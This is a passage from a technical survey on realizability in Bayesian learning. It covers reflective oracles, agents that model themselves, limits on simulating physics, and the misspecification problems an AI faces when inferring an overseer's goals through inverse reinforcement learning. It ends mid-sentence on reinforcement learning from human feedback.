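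Putnam's argument would seem to rule out a class that contains its own learner. Suppose that before each bit, a contrary machine queries whether the predictor's probability of a 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The machine belongs to the class, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem the forecasts almost surely converge to its true probabilities. But whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the machine is certain to output the bit with the lower forecast probability, so the forecast is off by more than 1/2. The forecasts can therefore converge only if they are exactly 1/2 from some point on. The machine then receives random answers, and its bits become more and more like fair coin tosses.

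The oracle also takes care of ties between actions. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the expected values of these actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, are $V_L$ and $V_R$. Leike and colleagues construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_L - V_R + 1}{2}$$

and the agent asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the answer may be random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. A machine with the oracle can therefore carry out the Bayes-optimal policy for the class. An environment that contains another such agent is one more member of the class.

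Two agents that know each other's programs can use the oracle to play matching pennies. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the matcher plays heads with probability $m$, and her opponent plays heads with probability $h$. For the matcher, heads is worth $h$ and tails $1 - h$, so the formula reduces to $h$ and she asks the oracle whether $h$ is greater than 1/2. Her opponent asks whether $1 - m$ is greater than 1/2. If $h$ were above 1/2, she would always play heads, so he would always play tails and $h$ would be 0. If $h$ were below 1/2, she would always play tails, so he would always play heads and $h$ would be 1. The only consistent solution is for both probabilities to be 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, with the oracle supplying any randomness they need.

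### An oracle that a program can approximate

The fixed-point proof does not provide a way to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a search that does:

1. Number all the questions. At stage $k$, guess the probability of a yes to each of the first $k$ questions, to the nearest multiple of $1/2^k$.
2. Run the machines in those questions for $k$ steps, and check whether the guesses already break the rules.
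3. If they do not, refine them and add the next question. If every refinement fails, go back and change an earlier guess.

Because a reflective oracle exists, some series of guesses never fails. Each stage has only finitely many possible guesses, so the search returns to any given stage finitely many times and the guesses eventually settle. At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable. With this oracle, the Bayes-optimal policy is also limit-computable, unlike AIXI.

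### Learning part of a rule

Kusum uses the reflective predictor to solve the problem that joint AIXI could not solve. Suppose every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits. Let the hypothesis $\nu$ give each copied bit a probability of 1 and use the predictor's own forecasts for the odd-numbered bits. This hypothesis is in the class because a machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts.

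The predictor $\xi$ dominates $\nu$, so its total log loss exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most some fixed number of bits, $B$. On the adversary's bits the two lose exactly the same amount, and these losses cancel. On the copied bits $\nu$ loses nothing. Therefore

$$\sum_{t \text{ even}} -\log_2 \xi(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) \;\le\; B$$

If $B$ were 20, the predictor would give a copied bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence. This proof does not work for the ordinary Solomonoff prior. No program can approximate that prior's forecasts from below, so a hypothesis built from them need not be in the prior's class.

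The predictor learns the copying rule even if the adversary's bits come from a process outside the class, in which case its prior leaves out the true environment. Kusum proves a similar result for rules that involve chance, such as copying 90% of the time, and for rules that only set limits on a probability. For instance, if the chance of a 1 always lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach that range. The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence if the calibration tests change smoothly with the forecast.

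### Games with known and unknown rules

Leike and colleagues also said in 2016 that their class satisfied the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but Wyeth and colleagues report that the 2016 paper did not fully prove this. They prove it for any computable repeated game whose rules the players know, with priors that cover every strategy a machine with the oracle can carry out. By the theorem, play in these games therefore comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, because some randomizing strategies in the class have no similar non-random strategy in it.

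Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range and the payoffs here are computable. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, because it has enough freedom in how it completes machines that run forever.

If the players must also learn the rules, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players with dogmatic priors play matching pennies. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while her opponent always plays heads and wins only a third of the rounds. He could easily do better, but he believes that any other move would probably leave him with no further rewards. Thompson sampling overcomes this problem. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, each player who uses it plays an approximate best reply with probability converging to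 one. The players need not know at the start that anyone else is there.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Catt and colleagues proposed an agent called Self-AIXI in 2023. It predicts its future actions, rather than planning them, using a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy. It then chooses the present action with the best expected outcome given those predictions. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

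The original results about Self-AIXI depend on the assumption that its class of policies contains its actual policy, but they include no construction of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. The convergence results also require a technical condition on how the agent behaves after histories it would not produce, and nobody has shown that any combination of classes meets this condition.

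Self-AIXI keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from those about its environment, whereas the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. As in joint AIXI, an agent's own actions then count as evidence about the rest of the world, but here the hypothesis class includes the process that produces those actions.

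This can change what an agent does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; otherwise the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes that the other player will match its choice with probability $s$, whichever choice it makes, it expects $3s$ points from cooperating and $s + 4(1 - s) = 4 - 3s$ from defecting. It therefore cooperates if $s$ is more than 2/3, whereas in a Nash equilibrium both players would defect.

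*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a Solomonoff-style prior over universes always creates some link between an agent's policy and its environment. The link arises because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. To give these agents a grain of truth, the paper introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. This predictor can consistently model universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and the paper proves that one exists.

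### Sharing an oracle

The results about games assume that all players consult the same reflective oracle. Suppose two players each win a point if they both play heads or both play tails. One reflective oracle may lead both to play heads, and another may lead both to play tails. If the players use different oracles, one may play heads and the other tails, each expecting the other to match. They might learn from this, but each player's hypothesis class contains only strategies computable with that player's own oracle, which may not include the other player's strategy.

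Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this assumption for real players, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend when an agent is only predicting itself.

### What this means for bounded agents

An agent with a reflective oracle avoids irreflexivity, and its prior can include worlds that contain the agent and its equals. Whether it can include a particular world depends on how that world reacts to the agent. The box described earlier flashes red if the agent's probability of red is below one half, and green otherwise. At exactly one half, the box always flashes green, whereas a machine with the oracle would get a random answer. The hypothesis class therefore excludes the box, and an agent with a reflective oracle would have a misspecified prior in any world that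 contained one.

For bounded agents, the case for irreflexivity has to rest on limited time and memory, and a reflective oracle does not relax those limits. A bounded agent could only approximate the oracle, so the agent would be a computable predictor and Putnam's argument would apply to it. Searching for the oracle's answers is also too slow to be practical. The first ten questions alone have about $10^{30}$ possible sets of guesses, although the program need not try them all. Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

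A small group of bounded agents could still use the idea. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for a finite set of machines that query the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times, a program can find consistent answers by computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite game. If there are $n$ questions and each machine calls the oracle at most $B$ times, the game has $n(2B + 1)$ players. The game for $R$'s question has three players, and the game for a hundred questions with up to ten calls per machine has 2,100.

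If someone computed these answers in advance and gave the agents a table of them, the agents could predict one another correctly without running each other's programs. But a program that makes such a table has to work out what every machine in the table would do, so it cannot include itself. If the agents' world contains the computer that made the table, or any other machine the table leaves out, the agents have to model that machine in some other way, within the time they have.

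## If the laws of physics are simple, is the true world already in the prior?

An agent living in the Game of Life could store all the laws of its world in three sentences. The laws of our universe may also be short enough to write down. The Solomonoff prior includes every program that generates data, so if some program generates our universe, the prior gives it a positive probability. According to this objection, the size of the universe doesn't matter, because even a small agent could write down that program without storing a copy of the universe.

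### Physics in twenty kilobytes

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates how long the recipe would be. For the sake of argument, he treats the standard model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity as a complete description of the world. He guesses that the equations, their 20 or so measured constants and the mathematics behind them would fill about three pages. A program that simulates the universe might take ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes, and the shortest such program might be only a tenth as long.

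If the program were 20,000 bytes long, its weight in the Solomonoff prior would be about $2^{-160{,}000}$. Despite this tiny weight, the log-loss bound implies that over the whole life of the universe, the Solomonoff predictor would lose at most about 160,000 bits more than a predictor that knew the program from the start, which is less data than a single photograph usually contains.

The weight also depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg notes that the shortest programs for a given sequence in two different languages can differ in length by any amount. The objection therefore assumes a language in which the program for our physics is short.

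Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, makes an even stronger case for simplicity. He measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A picture of the Mandelbrot set, for example, looks intricate but contains little information, because a one-sentence rule determines which points belong to the set. Tegmark suggests that the early universe was similarly simple, and that gravity then amplified tiny quantum fluctuations into galaxies. A program for today's universe needs only that early state and the laws that act on it.

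Tegmark adds that the program's running time does not affect this measure of information, but running time matters greatly to an agent that wants to use the program.

### Stating, evaluating and predicting

An agent might have the true hypothesis in any of three senses:

- **It can state the hypothesis.** The text fits in its memory.
- **It can evaluate the hypothesis.** It can work out what probability the hypothesis gives to the observations it has already made.
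- **It can predict with the hypothesis.** It can work out the probability of the next observation before that observation arrives.

Short laws guarantee only that the agent can state the hypothesis. If its simulation lags behind the world, the agent can work out what the hypothesis implies about the distant past but cannot use it to predict the future. In the clique example, the learner could evaluate both rules on a graph it had chosen for the purpose, but not on most large graphs.

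Bayesian updating requires evaluation, because a hypothesis gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to the observations.

Suppose, for example, that a program $Q$ outputs either 0 or 1, but only after $10^{30}$ steps. An agent considers two hypotheses about a lamp equally likely. Under the first, the lamp is on if $Q$ outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. The second is the reverse. The agent then sees that the lamp is on. An ideal Bayesian would know $Q$'s output and become certain of the correct hypothesis. The real agent cannot run $Q$ for that long, so it still gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, even though its prior is realizable and both hypotheses are short.

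### How much calculation physics might take

A physical system with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd used this limit to estimate that the universe has performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations on about $10^{90}$ bits since the big bang. (If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to $10^{120}$.) Lloyd interprets these figures as the minimum number of operations and bits that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately.

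The fastest supercomputer in the November ranking by TOP500 (2026) is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which performs about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations per second. If it had been running since the big bang, it would have performed about $10^{36}$. Even if each counted as 100,000 of Lloyd's elementary operations, the total would still be too small by a factor of about $10^{79}$.

Simulating only the agent's surroundings would take far less work, but still an enormous amount. By Lloyd's formula, one kilogram of matter can perform up to $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations in a second, which would take LineShine roughly $10^{25}$ years. This figure counts all the energy in the matter, most of which plays no part in everyday events, so an accurate simulation might need far fewer steps. There may also be shortcuts for computing the few facts that reach the agent's senses, but the brevity of the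 laws is no evidence that such shortcuts exist.

### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

An agent could therefore know the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe and still be unsure what happens next. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Their video game player, Alexei, never has this kind of uncertainty.

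Demski and Garrabrant explain that the realizability problem returns if the agent treats logical uncertainty in the usual Bayesian way, giving probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "$Q$ outputs 1", and updating them whenever it proves something. The problem returns because no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory.

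If there were one for arithmetic, a program could go through every statement in turn, accepting either the statement or its negation, whichever was more probable given what it had already accepted. It would end up with a consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set.

A computable agent's probabilities must therefore conflict with some consequences of its theory. Demski and Garrabrant report that as the agent updates on more proofs, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

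The agent can also lose money to anyone who has calculated further than it has. If it thinks "$Q$ outputs 1" is 50% likely, it will sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true for 50 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if it is false for the same price. Someone who has already run $Q$ can buy the winning ticket. Logical induction, one proposal that Demski and Garrabrant describe, protects the agent only against bets based on quick calculations.

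Simple physics therefore doesn't give a computable agent a realizable prior about everything it needs to know. Even if the agent has no doubts about the laws, no hypothesis it can fully compute is right about all their mathematical consequences.

### What the laws leave out

Even an agent with unlimited computing power would need more than the laws to predict what it will see. Hutter lists the initial conditions, the outcomes of random events, the observer's location and the observer's powers of perception. He compares theories by their total length, including these extras:

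$$\text{length}(Q) + \text{length}(S) + |\log_2 P(o)|$$

Here $Q$ is a program that assigns a probability to every possible history of the universe, including its starting state. $S$ is a program that finds the observer in a history and computes what the observer perceives. $P(o)$ is the probability the two programs together assign to the actual observations $o$, so the last term is their log loss.

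Random outcomes add to the last term but not to the programs. A short hypothesis about quantum events can be exactly true without containing their outcomes, just as one about coin flips can.

Data that looks random might not be. Hutter gives the example of a string that begins 110010010000111111, which are the first binary digits of $\pi$. A theory that treats the string as coin flips has a very short program but loses one bit per digit, while a slightly longer program that computes $\pi$ loses nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that quantum randomness also comes from a short program. If he is right, anyone who found the program could predict every quantum event.

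A hypothesis can also average over starting conditions that the agent doesn't know, and this loses little predictive accuracy if the universe began in a state as simple as Tegmark suggests.

But the simplicity Tegmark describes belongs to the universe as a whole. He assumes that quantum mechanics holds without exception, so every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. All the branches together have a short description, but an observer sees only one branch, and describing any one branch takes an enormous amount of information. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* replies that it is unclear whether science deals with the information in the whole universe or only with the part that observers see.

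For a Bayesian, this dispute doesn't affect realizability. The information that picks out a branch counts as log loss, as it does for any other random outcome, and a short program can still give the right probabilities. But to evaluate that program, the agent has to add up the probabilities of all the branches that contain its observations.

### Finding the observer

A complete history of the universe doesn't specify which inhabitant is making the observations, so Hutter calculates how many more bits that takes. Roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so numbering them by age picks out the sun with about 75 bits. Another 3 bits pick out the earth from the eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than the 160,000 bits for the laws of physics.

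This count assumes a program that can recognize stars, planets and people in a particle simulation. Giving the observer's coordinates instead makes that program unnecessary. It takes about 800 bits to specify a position in the visible universe and a moment in its history to the finest scale physicists consider meaningful, or about 200 bits for each of the four coordinates.

The program $S$ must also translate physical states into percepts. For a robot, it has to specify which voltages in which wires count as a bright pixel. Hutter's 111 bits don't include this translation. Demski and Garrabrant mention a proposal in which a separate "bridging hypothesis" connects an agent's knowledge of itself to its hypotheses about the universe, but they are not sure that this is the right structure.

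In our universe, then, the location probably costs much less than the laws. But this isn't true of every world with simple laws.

### A toy world with a short law

Imagine a row of cells that starts at a right-hand edge and continues to the left forever. Number the cells 0, 1, 2 and so on from the edge. Cell $i$ contains a digit $d_i$ and a carry $c_i$, which are both 0 at the start. At each step, all the cells change at once according to the rule

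$$\text{new } d_i = d_i \oplus c_{i-1}, \qquad \text{new } c_i = d_i \times c_{i-1}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they are the same. The edge always supplies cell 0 with a carry of 1.

The row counts up in binary, but each carry takes a step to reach the next cell, so cell $i$ runs $i$ steps late. The table shows the digits in the first three cells.

| Time | Cell 2 | Cell 1 | Cell 0 |
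|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| 7 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| 8 | **1** | 1 | 0 |

After a short delay, an observer who stays at cell 3 sees eight ones, eight zeros, eight ones and so on. Specifying her location takes only a few bits, and the law then predicts everything she sees.

Now consider an observer who sets off from cell 0 at time $t$ and moves one cell to the left at every step. He sees the binary digits of $t$ in reverse order, followed by zeros forever. The bold digits in the table show what he sees if he leaves at time 6: 0, 1, 1. (In binary, 6 is 110.)

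For every finite sequence of binary digits, there is a travelling observer who sees it. To pick out the observer who sees a particular sequence of 20 digits, we have to specify one of about a million departure times, which takes 20 bits. Describing the law and the departure time therefore takes at least as many bits as listing the digits the observer sees.

Suppose he knows the law, considers all departure times before $2^{20}$ equally likely, and has seen 12 digits. That leaves 256 departure times, and in half of them the next digit is a 1. His prior is realizable and he can calculate its forecasts easily, but they are no better than guesses for the first 20 digits.

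Hutter makes this point with an even simpler world, the string of binary numbers written in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). This string contains every finite binary sequence, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A very short program prints the string, but specifying where the record begins takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

### When the observer has copies

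Hutter calculates his total by assuming that each observer has one fixed location. Kosoy argues that agents with many copies can create problems for Bayesian hypotheses even if the prior includes the true physics.

Her example is a population of robots that can each be in one of two states, which we can call red and blue. They have three actions:

- Action A makes a second copy of each red robot and does nothing to blue ones.
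- Action B makes a second copy of each blue robot and does nothing to red ones.
- Action C makes each robot red or blue, with a one in two chance of either.

Copies inherit the memories of the original. Suppose four robots perform C, which turns two of them red and two blue. If they all then perform A, there are four red robots and two blue ones, so two thirds remember that C turned them red. If they perform B instead, only one third remember this.

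A robot picked at random will therefore remember C producing red about two thirds of the time if its population alternates between C and A, and about one third of the time if it alternates between C and B. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives each percept a probability that depends only on what happened before it. But here the right probability for the result of C depends on what the robots do afterwards, so no such hypothesis fits both populations. Kosoy thinks that infra-Bayesian agents can learn environments like this and that Bayesian agents most probably cannot.

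The physics is simple and computable throughout. Action C always has a one in two chance of producing red, and a robot that believes this is right about how its world works. Whether the example counts as a failure of realizability depends on whether we want a robot's hypothesis to predict how often physical events occur or what a typical copy will remember.

### Is physics computable?

The simple-laws objection also assumes that some program generates our universe, which may be false. Physical theories use real numbers, and most real numbers are uncomputable, meaning that no program can print their digits. If even one constant of nature is uncomputable, no program describes the laws exactly.

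Hutter argues that this would make little practical difference. For a smooth model, $n$ observations determine each constant only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so we need about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to write the constant down as precisely as the data allow. After a million observations, this is about 10 bits per constant, or 200 bits for 20 constants.

Continuous space is not a serious obstacle for him either. We could describe a world of moving particles by listing a one or a zero for every point with rational coordinates, depending on whether a particle is there. But that list may not be computable.

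According to Sterkenburg, anyone who says that computable hypotheses cover every possible case is committed to something like the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that nature is computable. He considers this claim hard to evaluate.

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior can reply that they don't need the true world to be in the prior, because the log-loss bound compares the predictor with computable predictors and holds on every sequence. For example, suppose a box goes through a list of all programs and correctly announces whether each one eventually stops. No program can do this for the whole list, so the true hypothesis about the box is not in the Solomonoff class, but the bound still holds.

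But a short program can reproduce the first million answers. Like Legg's predictor, it stores one number. Here that number is how many of the first million programs stop, which takes 20 bits to store. The program runs all million until that many have stopped. The Solomonoff predictor's loss over the first million answers is therefore at most 20 bits plus the length of the rest of the program, and doubling the number of answers raises this bound by only about one bit. The predictor gives zero probability to the box being right forever, but it soon gives high probability to nearly all of the box's answers.

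Other uncomputable sequences contain no patterns that a program could exploit. One is the binary expansion of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. The Solomonoff predictor loses about one bit per digit on this sequence, but no computable predictor does noticeably better.

Sterkenburg compares this defence to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction in general. Reichenbach accepted that induction might fail, but argued that it would succeed if any method could. Sterkenburg points out that the log-loss bound proves slightly less than this, because a mixture can fail to converge to the right forecasts on a sequence even when one of its predictors does.

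### A Solomonoff predictor inside the world

This defence applies only to the Solomonoff predictor itself, which no program can compute. If a physical device produced the predictor's exact forecasts, the history of the world would include them, so no program could generate that history either. The predictor's own percepts might still follow a computable rule, provided that its forecasts did not affect them.

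A world whose inhabitants only approximate the Solomonoff predictor can be computable. The Solomonoff prior then gives that world a positive weight, but none of its inhabitants has that prior. The best they can do is something like Soares's predictor, which limits the length and running time of its programs. An inhabitant of our universe could easily allow programs of 20,000 bytes, so the program for its own world might well be among those it considers. But unless there is a shortcut, that program would reach the time limit before it made any prediction.

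## Why can an AI not hold an exact model of the person who oversees it?

A person is far smaller than the universe, so an AI that cannot model its whole world exactly might still be able to model one person exactly. This matters for value learning, an approach to AI safety in which an AI uses people's behavior to work out what they want. The AI needs a model of how a person's goals lead to her choices.

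### Inferring a goal from choices

Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. They usually represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that might happen. The AI then needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. Under the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, better options are exponentially more likely. If option $a$ is worth $Q(a)$ to the person, she chooses it with probability

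$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the better option. If it is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose a woman chooses between an apple and a piece of cake every day. The apple is worth 2 to her and the cake 1, but the sight of the cake tempts her, and she takes it on 14 days out of 20. An AI initially considers two goals equally likely, the true one and one with the values swapped. It assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, so it expects her to take the option she prefers 73% of the time. Each cake she takes multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by $e$, or about 2.7, and each apple divides them by $e$. After 20 days the odds are $e^{8}$, or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong goal. After 100 days at the same rate, they are more than $10^{17}$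 to 1.

Now suppose the AI knows that temptation adds 2 to the cake's appeal when she chooses, without changing what the cake is worth to her. The table shows how likely she is to take the cake under each rule.

| Assumed rule | If she prefers the apple | If she prefers the cake |
|---|---|---|
| No temptation | 27% | 73% |
| Temptation adds 2 | 73% | 95% |

With the second rule, the same 20 choices favour the true goal by about 800 to 1.

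The table shows 73% twice because a woman who prefers cake and feels no temptation behaves exactly like one who prefers apples but feels tempted. An AI could therefore have an exact model of either woman's behaviour and still be wrong about what she wants.

### Could an AI larger than a brain contain one?

Irreflexivity excludes only hypotheses at least as complex as the agent. If simulating a person takes 1,000 steps per decision and an AI has a million, the AI has time to run the simulation. So it seems that a large enough AI could hold an exact model of its overseer, though not of its world.

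In practice, nobody can read the complete state of a living brain. The AI can still avoid a misspecified prior by giving some probability to every state the brain might be in, but the number of candidates doubles with each unknown bit. With ten unknown bits there are 1,024 possible brains, and the AI in the example has time to simulate fewer than 1,000. A real brain would leave far more than ten bits unknown. The AI may find shortcuts, but being able to simulate one brain doesn't mean it can simulate a whole hypothesis class of them.

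The overseer also reacts to the AI and forms beliefs about it, but this alone does not rule out an exact model of her. The model can take the AI's messages as input and include her beliefs about the AI, true or false, as part of her brain. Two players who model each other cannot always both be right, but here only the AI needs an exact model. Prediction becomes impossible in principle only if she can see the AI's private forecasts of her choices and acts so that none of them comes true. An overseer is more likely than most people to have this access, since her job may include inspecting the AI's internal calculations.

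Her choices also depend on the rest of the world. If a colleague phones her, the AI can't predict what she does next, even with a perfect simulation of her brain, unless it knows what the colleague said. Its model of how she would respond to each possible call may be exactly right, but to forecast her actual response it would also have to model the colleague and everyone who influenced the colleague. This limit is practical if the AI could listen to the call, but it is stricter if she acts on the results of a calculation that has no shortcut and is too long for the AI to carry out.

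Finally, an AI has to start learning from people before it is large enough to simulate a person. Until then, it has to rely on a simpler model of human choice, such as the Boltzmann rule. In theory, developers could avoid this problem by delaying that learning until the AI is large enough.

None of these points shows that a large AI could never have an exact model of an ordinary person. Skalse and Abate judge in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that nobody will realistically build an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. This is a plausible judgement about what is practical, but it does not prove that an exact model is impossible.

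### Separating goals from mistakes

Some limits would remain even if the AI could predict a person perfectly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the AI knows its environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation. The AI then has to explain her behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which includes all her biases and turns a reward function into a policy.

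Every reward function fits the overseer's behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces what she actually does. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward an agent obtains. If no reward function is ruled out, then whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

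The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd ones that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

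Each of these explanations consists of a description of her behaviour and a few extra instructions. Any correct explanation must generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. This assumes a programming language in which operations such as "take the highest" are short.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain her behaviour, so do the reversed reward function and a planner that reverses it back. The second explanation is at most slightly longer than the first.

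Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and give arguments, that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, a reasonable explanation has to state the size of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the absurd explanations but still would not rule out the reversed goal.

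Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone. In the cake example, we might assume that what the woman says she wants after reflection counts for more than what she takes from the table. A full brain simulation could show how temptation affects her, but someone would still have to decide whether the temptation is part of what she wants.

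### Which errors are tolerable?

If the AI's rule has to be simple, we need to know which mistakes in it are tolerable. Skalse and Abate asked when an AI with unlimited data but the wrong rule would still infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

An AI that assumes people always act optimally cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward function with the correct optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The woman in the cake example breaks this condition because she usually takes the worse option. If the AI must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about $\beta$.

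None of the standard rules is robust to an error in the discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. It shows that however small the error in $\gamma$, the inferred function can be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated.

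The reason is that large rewards can cancel out. Suppose a reward function charges a person 9,900 points for entering a room and pays her 10,000 for leaving it one step later. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a visit is worth

$$-9{,}900 + 0.99 \times 10{,}000 = 0$$

An AI that assumes this value cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes the charge and the payment. If it wrongly includes them and later plans with her actual discount factor of 0.98, a visit appears to lose her 100 points, which could outweigh everything she cares about. If the amounts are a hundred times larger, an error of 0.0001 in $\gamma$ has the same effect.

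Errors about how the world works cause the same problem. Suppose an action leads to either a reward of 10,000 or a penalty of 10,000. If the AI believes the two are equally likely, it calculates an expected value of zero. If the true chances are 51% for the reward and 49% for the penalty, the expected value is 200.

Real people probably don't have reward functions like these. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the AI to a smaller set of reward functions might avoid the problem, but the set must still contain the person's true reward function. This solution would therefore need another realizability assumption, about the person's goals.

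### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too begin with a negative result. For any assumed rule and any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the rule as we like but whose goal the AI gets badly wrong. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the AI observed, but they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

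Their positive result concerns a reward function with parameters $\theta^*$, for which the AI infers $\tilde\theta$. They prove that

$$\text{average of } \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times D$$

where $D$ is the average extra log loss, measured with natural logarithms, from using the AI's rule to predict the person's choices instead of her true probabilities. As the model improves, the bound on the error in the inferred goal shrinks in proportion.

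The theorem assumes that only one set of parameters fits the data best. It also assumes "strong log-concavity", meaning that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ as the parameters change. These assumptions explain why the theorem doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's. If one of the parameters is the size of the cancelling payments for visiting the room, changing it doesn't change the predicted choices. The curve is then flat in that direction, so strong log-concavity fails for every positive $c$.

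Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions, and to measuring errors by the distance between parameters. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for some outcome are numerically close, but an AI that maximizes one will do the opposite of an AI that maximizes the other.

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on simulated people with various biases and on ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as its model moved from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played. But the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in a policy they had already trained to copy the players. The test shows that a better model helps, but it doesn't show that anyone can find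 one for a harder task.

An earlier study, *Human irrationality* (2021), found that modeling short-sighted people as Boltzmann-rational led to very poor inferences. In many cases, however, identifying the type of bias was enough, even with the wrong value for its strength.

More recent work has weakened some of the assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour in every environment fits a reward function near her true one. An AI that learns from her then does about as well in a new environment as she would, apart from the usual learning error. A guarantee like this would be of little use to the woman in the cake example, because doing as well as she does means serving cake on most days.

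*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to get what they want. Even if their average regret shrinks to zero, they may never reveal how they rank the options they reject. Assuming instead that they follow the Boltzmann rule gives better guarantees, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would already have to know exactly how good each option is.

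The AI can also check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person does. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on work in which robots flag behaviour they cannot explain, and uses the unexplained behaviour to decide what to ask the person. This check can reveal that a hypothesis is missing, but not in the cake example, where the wrong goal predicts the woman's choices almost perfectly.

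### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models use the Boltzmann rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model gives each answer a score $r$ such that

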